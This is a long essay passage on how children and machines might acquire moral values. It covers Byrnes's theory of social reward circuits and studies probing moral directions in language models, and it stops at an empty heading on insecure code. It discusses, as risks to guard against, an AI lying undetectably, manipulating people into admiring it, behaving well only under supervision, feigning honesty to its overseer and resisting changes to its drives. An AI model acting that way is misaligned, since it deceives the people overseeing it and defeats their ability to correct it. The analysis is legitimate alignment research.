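Learning still needs a starting point. Railton thinks infants begin by trusting their senses, their memory and, to some extent, adults. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) adds a tendency to cooperate. Toddlers spontaneously help a stranger who is failing at a task, and share what they gain from working with a new partner. At three or four, children in a range of cultures question an authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, which we would not expect if they merely absorbed the rules around them.

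Railton also relied on the hill experiment, which the ManyBabies project has since failed to replicate. The failure weakens Railton's case less than the nativists', because a preference that children learn could well appear late. The inherited tendency to cooperate is a larger concession, since it serves some of the functions that nativists assign to innate morality, even though it is not a moral module. A child could also, like the con artist, understand people without caring about them. Railton appeals to empathy to address this problem, and accepts that a machine without feelings would have to give other people's goals weight for their own sake.

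### How a child comes to keep promises

Suppose a six-year-old girl has promised her friend a turn on her scooter but wants to keep riding. In all the accounts, she was born without a rule about promises, but they differ in how they explain why she gets off and gives her friend the turn.

| Account | What does most of the work | If she could break a promise unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Smiles and games followed when she shared before, and tears when she did not | She may break it, if the situation is too unlike those in which she learned |
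| Millidge | Stories, sayings and praise have made "keeping a promise" feel good and "liar" feel bad | She may keep it, because the words still apply |
| Sotala | The concept of keeping a promise has absorbed the value of what usually follows | She keeps it as long as the concept still feels good |
| Railton | She understands what her friend expects and how it feels to be let down | She keeps it if she cares how her friend would see it |

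Sotala's version can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose playing with her friend has a reward of 10, being trusted leads to playing, and keeping a promise leads to being trusted. With a γ of 0.9, being trusted has a value of 9 and keeping the promise has a value of 8.1, even though getting off the scooter brings no reward in itself. But if keeping promises stopped leading to anything good, a learner that kept updating V would eventually stop valuing it. To explain why an adult would keep a promise to someone who has died, Sotala has to assume that the feeling outlasts the rewards that produced it.

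The accounts are largely compatible. Early rewards could give the girl a habit of sharing, she could learn through language that a scooter and a secret both involve promises, and understanding her friend could stop her from looking for loopholes. The accounts leave open how much each of these contributes, which researchers could find out by comparing children who had the same rewards but heard different explanations.

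### Similar cultures, similar twins and innate responses

Cultures differ less than one might expect if people learn their values. Defenders of learning can explain this by pointing to similar bodies and rewards, as well as the shared problems that Haidt and Joseph mention. For example, Pope argues that nobody needs an innate fear of death to dislike it, because dying prevents people from getting almost everything else they value. Children often have to learn that death is not just a long sleep.

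Similarity within one culture is also weak evidence that a trait is innate. One of Turner's readers cites Segall and colleagues' 1966 study of the Müller-Lyer illusion, Fodor's standard example of an encapsulated process. American students saw the two lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari seemed not to experience the illusion at all. Segall and colleagues suggested that growing up among square corners produces the illusion. Later work has cast doubt on that explanation, since some children born blind experienced the illusion as soon as surgery gave them sight.

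Twin studies provide a more serious challenge. Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, calls shard theory a "relatively Blank Slate" view and cites a review of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, so genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people in the populations studied. Growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Personality traits such as agreeableness have a heritability of about 0.4. Heritability also often rises with age, as it does for helpful behaviour between two and seven, but Miller thinks shard theory implies it should fall.

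In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope replied that shard theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much, and guessed that genes explain about half of the variation. Byrnes suggested that people inherit slightly different reward functions. For example, a girl whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing may never encounter them in a sheltered childhood. As an adult she is more likely to find them, so her genes have more influence. Mathematical ability is also heritable, though evolution is very unlikely to have encoded algebra in the genome.

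These replies refute the claim that heritable values must be innate. The small effect of families is harder to explain if parents do most of the teaching. It is less of a problem for Millidge, because twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they reveal little about what that culture teaches everyone. If almost everyone in a country learned to condemn slavery, for example, a study of differences between its citizens would not detect this.

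Miller also objects that Turner's argument would equally imply that genes can't build hearts, since they have no way to "scan" a finished heart either. Pope answers that the argument concerns only connections between innate circuits and concepts that a brain learns later. Miller points out that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex. Byrnes agrees that its large-scale wiring is innate, but compares it to an untrained neural network, whose layers are connected in a definite order before it has learned anything.

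Many animals respond to specific things from birth or soon after. Newly hatched chicks follow a large moving object nearby, normally their mother, and then learn to recognise her. If the first such object is a person, they may follow that person instead. This mistake suggests that the innate part is a crude detector rather than a concept of a mother, as Turner's argument would predict. Fear of snakes may work in a similar way. Snake-like shapes seem to attract extra visual attention, which gives people more opportunities to learn to fear them.

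The same trick might produce something close to an innate moral rule. Genes cannot encode who someone's brother is, but they can reduce sexual attraction to whoever was most familiar in early childhood. This usually prevents attraction between siblings, but it fails when they grow up apart. Many people's disgust at incest could have developed from such a mechanism. Turner's argument is therefore more convincing against inherited moral knowledge than against inherited influences on particular moral views. With enough crude detectors of this kind, the distributed view would come close to the preparedness that moral foundations theory describes.

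### What a machine would need

On these accounts, an engineer who wanted to copy human morality would have to reproduce a learning history more than a part of the brain. Two identical machines could acquire different values if one earned rewards for honest answers and the other for pleasing ones. Udell (2022), in an overview also titled *Shard Theory*, describes the theory as an attempt to explain how the reward schedule shapes a learner's values, in both people and machines. The situations in which rewards arrive would therefore matter as much as the acts they reward. For example, if a machine earned rewards for keeping promises only when it was supervised, it might learn to keep them only under supervision.

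Developers have more control over this history than parents do. They choose the rewards and much of the data, whereas parents, as Byrnes points out, have no direct access to a child's reward centres or private thoughts. Developers can also search a network for a concept after it has formed, which genes cannot do. But developers have to supply a starting point that children are born with, including some tendency to pay attention to people and find their approval rewarding. Even if training history matters more than any built-in moral part, training could still fail without these simpler built-in parts.

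Heyes distinguishes between learning from others, which means acquiring their competence, and learning about them. A machine that read a million stories about promises might learn about people who keep promises without learning to keep them itself. On Millidge's and Sotala's accounts, the machine would come to value keeping promises only if training attached something like a good feeling to the concept.

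Railton doubts that there is a finished morality to program into machines. According to the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics (Lecture 3)* (2022), he observes that nobody has an "ethical algorithm", and that systems that learn have overtaken systems programmed with human expertise. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, he adds that people have no single value system to give machines, and suggests helping machines learn the most justified one. That leaves developers to decide what counts as justified when they choose the training.

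Railton also hopes that learned ethics would be harder to remove. An engineer could delete a separate moral part without harming the rest of the machine, but if moral sensitivity grew out of the same abilities as general intelligence, removing it should damage that intelligence too. Psychopathic people fit this idea because they often plan badly and control their impulses poorly, but Machiavellian people don't, since some are intelligent and do well for years by exploiting others. Railton answers that they live off communities of trust they could not have built, but a machine that people have already brought into such a community would not need to build one.

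## Social drives in the reward function: Steven Byrnes's proposal

The learning accounts all need some innate starting point, such as a tendency to find people's approval rewarding, but they leave open how genes could build one. Byrnes has tried to explain how. He agrees with Turner that genes cannot locate a learned concept such as "friend" or "promise" in advance, but he thinks the brain instead learns which of its own thoughts go with a few innate reactions. If he is right, an engineer could make a machine care about people without writing any moral concepts into it.

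### A part that learns and a part that rewards

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, the Learning Subsystem, includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It starts out more or less random and builds its knowledge from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that genes specify. It contains the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

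The Steering Subsystem has crude senses of its own. The superior colliculus, an area of the brainstem, receives signals from the eyes and reacts to simple patterns of shape and movement. A spider detector that works this way would also react to a centipede, and would miss an odd-looking spider that sat still. Byrnes thinks humans have similar detectors for other people's faces, voices, touch and way of walking.

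People also become nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, which no innate detector could work out. Byrnes explains this by short-term predictors, small groups of cells in the Learning Subsystem that learn to predict the innate reactions. In the simplest version, a predictor's output is a weighted sum of the activity of the cells that feed into it. After each event, the weight on cell i changes by

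Δwᵢ = η(s − output)xᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of the cell, s is the reaction that the Steering Subsystem actually produced, and η is the learning rate.

Suppose that seeing a spider produces a reaction of 1, that a child's "spider" cell then has an activity of 1, and that η is 0.5. Starting from 0, the weight rises to 0.5 after one spider, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. When the word "spider" later activates the same cell, the predictor outputs 0.875, and the Steering Subsystem reacts much as if it had detected a spider. Genes only had to connect the predictor to many cells, and learning picked out the useful ones, so genes did not have to specify where the child would store the concept.

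For the predictor to learn correctly, the right thought has to be active at the right moment. If someone is daydreaming about a concert when a spider appears, the predictor could attach fear to the concert. Byrnes suggests that the Steering Subsystem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, and by setting η to about zero while a person is only imagining things.

### Reading another person's feelings

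No innate detector can observe what someone else feels. Byrnes proposes that people read other people's feelings with predictors that learned from their own. Take the girl with the scooter again, and suppose she keeps riding until her friend turns to her, looking disappointed:

1. The friend's face sets off innate detectors, which switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species.
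2. The girl's attention turns to her friend, and for a fraction of a second her brain ignores the signals from her own body.
3. Her cortex settles on the feeling that best fits what she sees, which is disappointment.
4. A predictor that learned from her own past disappointments responds, and sends a signal of displeasure to the Steering Subsystem.
5. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the displeasure as her friend's, and gives the girl a negative reward.

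The predictor must not learn from moments like this. The girl herself hasn't been disappointed, so if η stayed above zero, the predictor would gradually stop responding to her friend's disappointment, and her sympathy would fade.

This is a detailed version of the indirect route that Turner asked to see evidence for. The girl's genes supply a face detector, a few basic feelings and a flag, and she learns everything she knows about promises from experience. The Steering Subsystem has a signal for displeasure but none for learned concepts such as saxophones, so Byrnes argues that social instincts can respond directly only to what someone seems to feel, not to what they see or believe. An innate aversion to deceiving people would have to respond to their beliefs, so on this theory people must learn to value honesty from how others feel about lies and liars.

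### Four social rewards

Two further innate signals determine what the other person's feelings are worth. One registers whether the person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the other, physiological arousal, tracks how much is at stake. Byrnes's description amounts roughly to

reward = f × a × p

where f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, a is arousal, and p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, which is negative if they are suffering. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, with an f of 1. If a is 0.2 for the neighbour and 0.8 for the boss, the boss's smile is worth four times as much. If f is −1, an enemy's misery is rewarding.

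In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the results into four kinds of reward, depending on f and on whether the other person is thinking about the one who gets the reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the one who gets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: a friend's happiness feels good and a friend's suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: a friend's admiration feels good and a friend's disapproval feels bad |
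| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: an enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: making an enemy angry feels good |

Byrnes thinks the brain does not need a separate detector for being liked, because the circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says "hey", and people who do this are nearly always thinking about whoever they are addressing. A person who hardly notices people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact would therefore learn to seek admiration more than to feel compassion. Byrnes also suggests that psychopathic people have low arousal, which would weaken all four rewards but not hunger.

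### Compassion, pride and cruelty

Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to see a friend suffer, which gives people a reason to help but also a reason to look away. Byrnes says people can also escape the feeling by dehumanising the sufferer, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or does not matter, or persuading themselves that nothing is wrong. He thinks people often keep paying attention partly because they like to see themselves as compassionate, which he attributes to Approval Reward.

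Approval Reward has wider effects, which Byrnes traces in *Social drives 2* (2025) from the wish for praise to norm-following and pride. If the girl's friend beams at her when she hands over the scooter, she gets a reward. Because predictors respond to thoughts as well as sights, she can later get a weaker reward by imagining how her friend would see her. Byrnes thinks most people do this constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that this is how pride works. Eventually "someone who keeps promises" becomes part of how she sees herself.

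The norms could be almost anything, and Byrnes's examples include honesty, ruthlessness and baggy jeans. Sripada and Stich's norm-learning mechanism is equally flexible, but in their account people learn norms from what their community punishes. Approval Reward instead makes people copy those they admire, which would explain why thirteen-year-olds adopt the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds.

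Byrnes argues that people may keep following such norms even when nobody can find out, because a gut reaction can persist despite a belief that contradicts it. For example, someone sitting on a sealed box with a huge spider inside may feel anxious even though they know the spider cannot get out.

One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that Approval Reward cannot explain why people began to punish those who break norms, because punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could arise in two stages. In the first, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, so Alice starts to see Beth as an enemy and gets angry. In the second, everyone has learned that people get angry at what they dislike, so anger at liars becomes a way to show that one values honesty. This is plausible, but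 the first stage depends on the hostile rewards. A machine without them might follow norms but be less inclined to enforce them.

Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward are the most direct sources of cruelty, because they make it pleasant to hurt an enemy. But the friendly rewards can also contribute, so removing the hostile ones would not remove every motive for cruelty. Byrnes notes that some people take pride in being vicious, as we would expect from Approval Reward if the people they admire are vicious too.

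### Neuroscience and conjecture

Byrnes is very confident about the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about how people read each other's feelings. He calls his account of particular social instincts, including the circuit behind the four rewards, speculative and at best oversimplified. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in an essay for Asterisk, supports the general picture but calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

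Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there. However, these areas also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which may need many cell types too. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company, and others that control mating. These findings show that the hypothalamus contains social drives, but they don't show that any of these drives responds to another animal's feelings.

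Songbirds provide the most relevant evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Cells that release dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward, respond according to how close each note comes to the remembered song, though the brain suppresses these responses when the bird sings to a mate. So a reward can depend on something an animal has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. But a remembered song is much simpler than a concept like "friend", and the experiments do not show that the brain attaches rewards to such concepts in the same way.

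Rats free trapped companions, but only those they feel friendly towards, which fits the idea of a friend-or-enemy signal. Byrnes concedes that an innate liking for the sound of a happy squeak might explain such behaviour without the rats reading each other's feelings at all. Nobody has yet found the cells that would carry the friend-or-enemy signal. Byrnes models that part of the theory on hunger, which the hypothalamus controls with two groups of cells that inhibit each other. He also does not know where the "thinking of a conspecific" flag is, but he suggests looking for it by finding the brainstem's face detector and testing each area it sends signals to.

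A commenter on *Social drives 1* gave everyday counterexamples, such as envying friends, admiring rivals, pitying wounded enemies and feeling guilty about things nobody will discover. Byrnes answered that envy is frustrated craving rather than a social instinct, and that people can switch within a second or two between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy. For example, a speaker might condemn Genghis Khan's massacres and praise his leadership in the same sentence. The commenter found each answer reasonable but complained that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" to the model as he went along.

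That is a serious complaint. The commenter proposed experiments, such as measuring whether people's smiling and frowning muscles alternate when they think about a rival. Byrnes doubted that these would settle much, because he could easily explain either result. An experiment can support one theory over another only if the two predict different results, and Byrnes said that he rarely has even two plausible hypotheses to compare. He also admitted that much of his reply was early brainstorming. For now, the theory shows that genes could in principle attach rewards to thoughts about other people, but it is still a guess that they do it this way.

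### Building the drives into a machine

Engineers could use the design even if human brains lack the circuits it proposes. But Byrnes's main reason for copying human drives is that they sometimes produce good people, and that reason does not support the design if human kindness has a different source.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a July 2026 post, imagines that researchers have built brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), which keeps learning as a brain does and plans with its own model of the world. So far it behaves like a ruthless sociopath, and the researchers ask Byrnes what reward function to give it. Byrnes expects AGI to be brain-like because he doubts that language models will reach general intelligence. Marblestone points out that if they do, the theory has little to offer AI safety.

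Byrnes would start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous, because a machine motivated only by people's pleasure might strap them all to tables and give them heroin. In humans, Approval Reward discourages such plans by making people care about others' wishes and about what kind of person they themselves are.

Developers could leave out the hostile rewards by making f always positive. Byrnes thinks such a machine could still resist bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He is less sure that it could understand people well. If it understands others' feelings through its own and has never felt spite, it may not recognise spite in them. He suggests that it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter on the July post doubted that the friendly and hostile halves can be separated, and expected a more capable machine to resist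 the attempt.

The design needs three ingredients:

1. The machine needs concepts of human emotions, with labels that the reward function can read.
2. It must use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Developers could direct its attention with ordinary face and speech detectors, and make paying attention to people slightly rewarding.
3. Those thoughts must trigger the rewards. Watching videos of people could be enough for Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward needs live conversation, because nobody in a video is reacting to the machine.

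Byrnes considers three ways to supply the emotion concepts. The machine could have humanlike emotions and learn to model them. Developers could let it form the concepts by watching people, then find and label them in its network. Or they could build the concepts by hand. He calls this last approach "evolved modularity" because he thinks most evolutionary psychologists wrongly believe that genes build these concepts in humans.

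Byrnes suspects that the hand-built version does not make sense. A machine with "grief" on a built-in list would still have to connect grief with a shaking voice, an unused chair and a cancelled wedding. Those connections make up most of the concept, and the machine can only get them by learning. A hand-built moral module would face the same difficulty with harm or betrayal. Byrnes leans towards searching the network. All three approaches would benefit from a detailed account of human emotions, but nobody has one, and he does not know whether the existing fragments would be enough.

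### What could go wrong

The machine might care about the wrong things. If its detectors miss some people, it could be as indifferent to them as most humans are to bacteria. If they react too easily, it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Better detectors would solve only part of the problem, because people's moral circles also change with what they read, whom they admire and whom they find it convenient to ignore. A commenter added that the machine's concern might fade with distance, so that it cared intensely about one country and very little about the rest.

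Byrnes also worries that niceness may depend on a balance of power, and his post explores this through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligent machine could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it.

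The optimist replies that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes also notices that he dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind, but is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he cares more about being honest than about being liked, and that such motives could survive extreme differences in power, but only if the machine develops them in the right way. Byrnes's introspection is weak evidence for this, especially as he has never had unchecked power. The optimist's example of a leader who stayed sane and humble is Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years, but Byrnes acknowledges in the dialogue that Lee's power was not absolute.

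Even real virtues might weaken over time. A machine that wants everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible, and also takes pride in respecting social norms, could obey every norm while gradually nudging people towards norms that permit the heroin. The optimist answers that a machine proud of respecting people would foresee this and object. Byrnes adds that there should be a useful range for Sympathy Reward between so weak that it does nothing and so strong that it overrides everything else. But the argument does not show that the balance would last, since a strength that works well in the first year could still allow a slow drift over a century. Byrnes accepts that the argument is not airtight and that nobody knows the right setting.

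Developers also face a dilemma over whether to let the machine's gut reactions keep changing. Suppose its predictors learn from a signal that labels smiling people as happy. If the predictors never stop learning and someone invents a drug that makes people smile whatever they feel, the machine will come to value the drug. If developers freeze the predictors early, the machine will still learn about the world in other ways, and its old reactions may no longer fit its new concepts. For example, a reaction to "person" that it learned from living bodies might not apply to a human mind running on a computer.

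The same difficulty affects values. Locking in "torture is bad" may make the machine brittle and unable to improve morally, but if developers lock in nothing, they cannot predict what it will want. Byrnes finds every option unacceptable on its face, but tentatively prefers to let reactions and values keep changing, because humanity already lives that way. He hopes the machine would use foresight to protect the values it cares about. A commenter similarly suggested a machine that predicts where its own changes will lead before it accepts them. Both solutions work only if the machine starts with values worth protecting.

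### Two routes to a virtue

Approval Reward could make a machine proud of honesty or of flattery, so developers need to influence which traits it comes to value. Byrnes describes two routes, using the example of a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the person-first route, Bob's friends or heroes admire people who know about wine. When he talks about wine, they are impressed, and he gets Approval Reward. Later he gets some of that reward just by imagining their reaction, and knowing about wine becomes part of his self-image.

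On the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving to drink wine. When he meets someone who talks about it with passion, his excitement about wine turns into admiration for that person. He can then feel proud of being the kind of person he admires. Byrnes also suggests that Bob may react as if other people shared his enthusiasm, which would make talking about wine feel like winning approval. If this reaction depends on a false belief about other people, an intelligent machine would soon correct the belief. Byrnes now suspects the reaction comes from a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which might last, but he is unsure how this works.

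The person-first route gives developers an obvious way to intervene, because they can choose whose approval the machine wants. Suppose they choose Hugh's. Hugh has shown approval every time the machine earned a reward, but the machine has not been honest every time. It is therefore more likely to learn to impress Hugh than to become what he would want it to be. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because it affects Hugh's reactions more directly.

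Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would give the machine an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, neither of which has moral content, and hope that they grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Real people's approval would still play some part, since the machine should share its findings with them. He believes his own scrupulous honesty developed this way. But people can love solving puzzles and still lie about other things, so curiosity alone can't be enough. The plan depends on enjoyment of the truth developing into pride in telling it, and Byrnes understands this step least.

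He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and explain the options to people, who might not believe it. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem worse to him. The plan also relies on a general type of reward function that, if his theory is right, has produced both scrupulous and cruel people. He therefore intends to study next how differences in the strength of innate drives lead to different adult personalities.

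## Moral structure in language models that had none built in

A language model starts with even less built in than Byrnes would give a machine. Before training, it is a network of random numbers, with no social drives, no attachment to a caregiver and no list of moral principles. During pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. If it ends up with something like human moral concepts, general learning can acquire them from text. That would count against the boldest premise in the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, that no general learning method can acquire such concepts from the evidence available. Children could still need innate help, because they get different evidence.

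Developers usually train the resulting "base" model further to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. This post-training deliberately teaches moral behaviour, so base models are a better test of whether moral structure appears without being built in.

### How to find a concept in a network

When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers represents the sentence as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If sentences about cruelty tend to lie further along some line than other sentences do, that line is a linear direction for cruelty. The simplest way to find one is to subtract one average from another:

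v = mean(sentences about cruelty) − mean(comparison sentences)

Suppose the space had only two dimensions, with the cruelty average at (3, 1) and the comparison average at (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling it to a length of 1. A sentence's score is then its first coordinate times 1 plus its second times 0. A new sentence at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, which is closer to the cruelty average's score of 3 than to the comparison average's score of 1.

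A probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction in the model's activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, and training adjusts the weights until the sum separates the two groups of sentences. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs, and checking whether its answers change.

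### Moral foundations as directions

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that match the five moral foundations other than liberty. They studied seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. They used about 200 short descriptions of wrongdoing for each foundation and a similar set about breaches of ordinary social norms. They computed each direction by subtracting averages, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

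All five directions worked in all seven base models, so post-training had not created them. The two groups of posts were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart, depending on the model and the foundation. Every direction ranked a labelled post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, but the weaker results are modest, since guessing would achieve 50% and the researchers reported each direction at the layer where it worked best.

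The effect of post-training on the directions varied by model. It made care stand out more in the smaller Llama model and sanctity stand out more in Mistral, but it weakened all five directions in the smallest Qwen model.

Steering a model by adding a foundation's direction made it give that foundation more weight on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting the direction did the opposite. The change was close to proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also affected answers about politics and general values in the way that studies of people would predict. So the models use these directions when they answer questionnaires, but a model that agrees compassion is important may not act compassionately.

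Yu and colleagues take their results as evidence that morality consists of several distinct concerns rather than just harm. Some of the separation may come from their method. Where a direction contrasts one foundation with the others, the subtraction removes most of what the foundations share. The descriptions also differ in subject, which was a problem in the brain-scanning studies too, and the web contains a lot of writing about moral foundations theory itself. The experiment is better evidence that base models can tell these subjects apart than that morality naturally divides into five parts.

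### Six probes and what they share

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a method that can detect what the moral foundations have in common. The study covers three base models with one to seven billion parameters, and six foundations, including liberty. Each foundation had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A separate probe for each foundation learned to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones.

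The probes reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy, but on only 16 test sentences per foundation. The relationships between the six directions are more informative. Reblitz-Richardson measured them by cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for anything moral, and close to 0 if it stored the foundations as unrelated subjects.

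The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26 in the smallest model, an angle of about 75 degrees. To check whether any six concepts would give this result, Reblitz-Richardson trained six non-moral probes in the same way, for properties such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.013, which is almost a right angle. So the moral directions are distinct but share a component that the non-moral ones lack.

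That component may reflect emotional charge rather than morality, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also emotionally charged. The study does not compare them with six kinds of sentence that are emotionally charged but not moral. It includes sentiment among its six non-moral concepts, but a single emotional concept cannot show whether several would share a direction.

Reblitz-Richardson also followed the smallest model through the early part of its pretraining:

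| Training step | Average cosine between foundations | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

At step 0, before any training, the probes did no better than chance at detecting moral distinctions in the network. The shared component appeared quickly during training, and then the foundations slowly became more distinct from one another.

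Other results suggest that the model does not organise moral content by these foundations. When a program grouped moral sentences by their activations, without foundation labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Directions computed from an independent set of descriptions had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original directions. The probes also did not show the theory's division between foundations that protect individuals and those that hold groups together, although with six foundations the test could not have reached statistical significance. Care and sanctity, which the theory puts on opposite sides of that division, were the pair that grouped together most often.

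One of the three models is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 64 small subnetworks and sends every token to eight of them. Earlier work by Reblitz-Richardson found that all the subnetworks carried moral information about equally and none specialised in it, although a model with this design might have been expected to develop a moral module.

The study then used dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. Each of the 15 pairs of foundations had 20 such stories and its own probe. About 12% of a dilemma's direction, measured as a share of its squared length, lay in the plane formed by its two foundations, compared with 4.4% for planes formed by unrelated foundations. Dilemmas that shared a foundation were also more alike than those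 that did not.

So the model builds its representation of a dilemma partly from the foundations involved. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself, but acknowledges that part of it is probably due to a difference in style, because the dilemmas are brief stories and the other sentences are plain statements.

### Moral judgments without human labels

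Researchers once assumed they would have to teach language models morality directly. The best-known attempt was Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues first presented in 2021 and described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations. Critics objected that Delphi's makers trained it on people's opinions even though they wanted it to learn what is right.

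Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked instead how much base models already know. They gave four base models claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and used an algorithm to label each claim true or false without any human answers:

1. The algorithm gives a few claims random labels.
2. It proposes a label for another claim, or a change to an existing label.
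3. It scores the whole set of labels.
4. It keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes even if it doesn't, so that it does not get stuck.

The score is roughly

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that the model gives to that label after reading the others. A good set of labels is therefore one in which each label is what the model would expect from the rest.

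On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, the labels agreed with human judgments at least 81% of the time for every model. The post-trained versions of the same models did worse when asked directly. On commonsense morality questions from another test, the algorithm raised accuracy from 65% to 86% in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and from 67% to 96% in a Mistral model. It helped less with utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, and the same two models reached only 60% on those. These figures may overstate the models' general moral knowledge, since the test questions were public and the pretraining data may have included some of them.

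The algorithm faces a version of the cake-eater problem. Swapping every "true" and "false" would leave each label fairly predictable from the others and introduce no new contradictions. The labels presumably come out the right way round because the models have learned from human text what people call polite or wrong. The algorithm therefore still relies on human judgments, which it gets from that text instead of from human labels.

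Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models recognise human rights equally for 213 social groups. Base models failed on about 12% of statements, post-trained models on 10%, and the algorithm on 4%. Some of these failures may be correct answers, because half of the statements concern the world as it is. For example, the groups include people from North Korea, and one of the rights is to leave one's own country. All the models made fewer errors on statements that people should have a right.

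### How human the judgments are

A model could give the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that models generalise from one moral situation to another mainly when the wording is similar. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort situations by moral foundation. BERT learned its training examples but did much worse on new ones. More training examples barely helped, although they did help when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

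Their explanation is that situations with the same moral label can have little else in common. For example, the people who labelled the data put both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" under authority. But a person might also struggle to guess that label for the birthday party, so some of the errors may come from doubtful labels. Liu and colleagues also found signs of reliance on similar examples in two larger models, but both were much smaller than the best current models.

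*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) provides clearer evidence of a difference between models and people. Saim and Jiang added emotion words to descriptions of everyday acts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". The seven models generally rated an act as more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. The most sensitive model's ratings shifted by more than a point in each direction on a seven-point scale. When models rated paired claims about what people deserve, emotion words reversed which claim a model rated higher in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shift. Larger models were less sensitive, so this weakness may disappear as models get larger.

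Models also give the moral foundations different weights than people do. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 post-trained models a survey that a representative sample of Americans had taken. The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. More capable models tended to differ more. Kirgis could not tell whether the differences came from pretraining or post-training, and American averages are only one possible standard. Learning to represent all the foundations evidently does not determine how much weight a model gives each one.

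### Insecure code and broad harm

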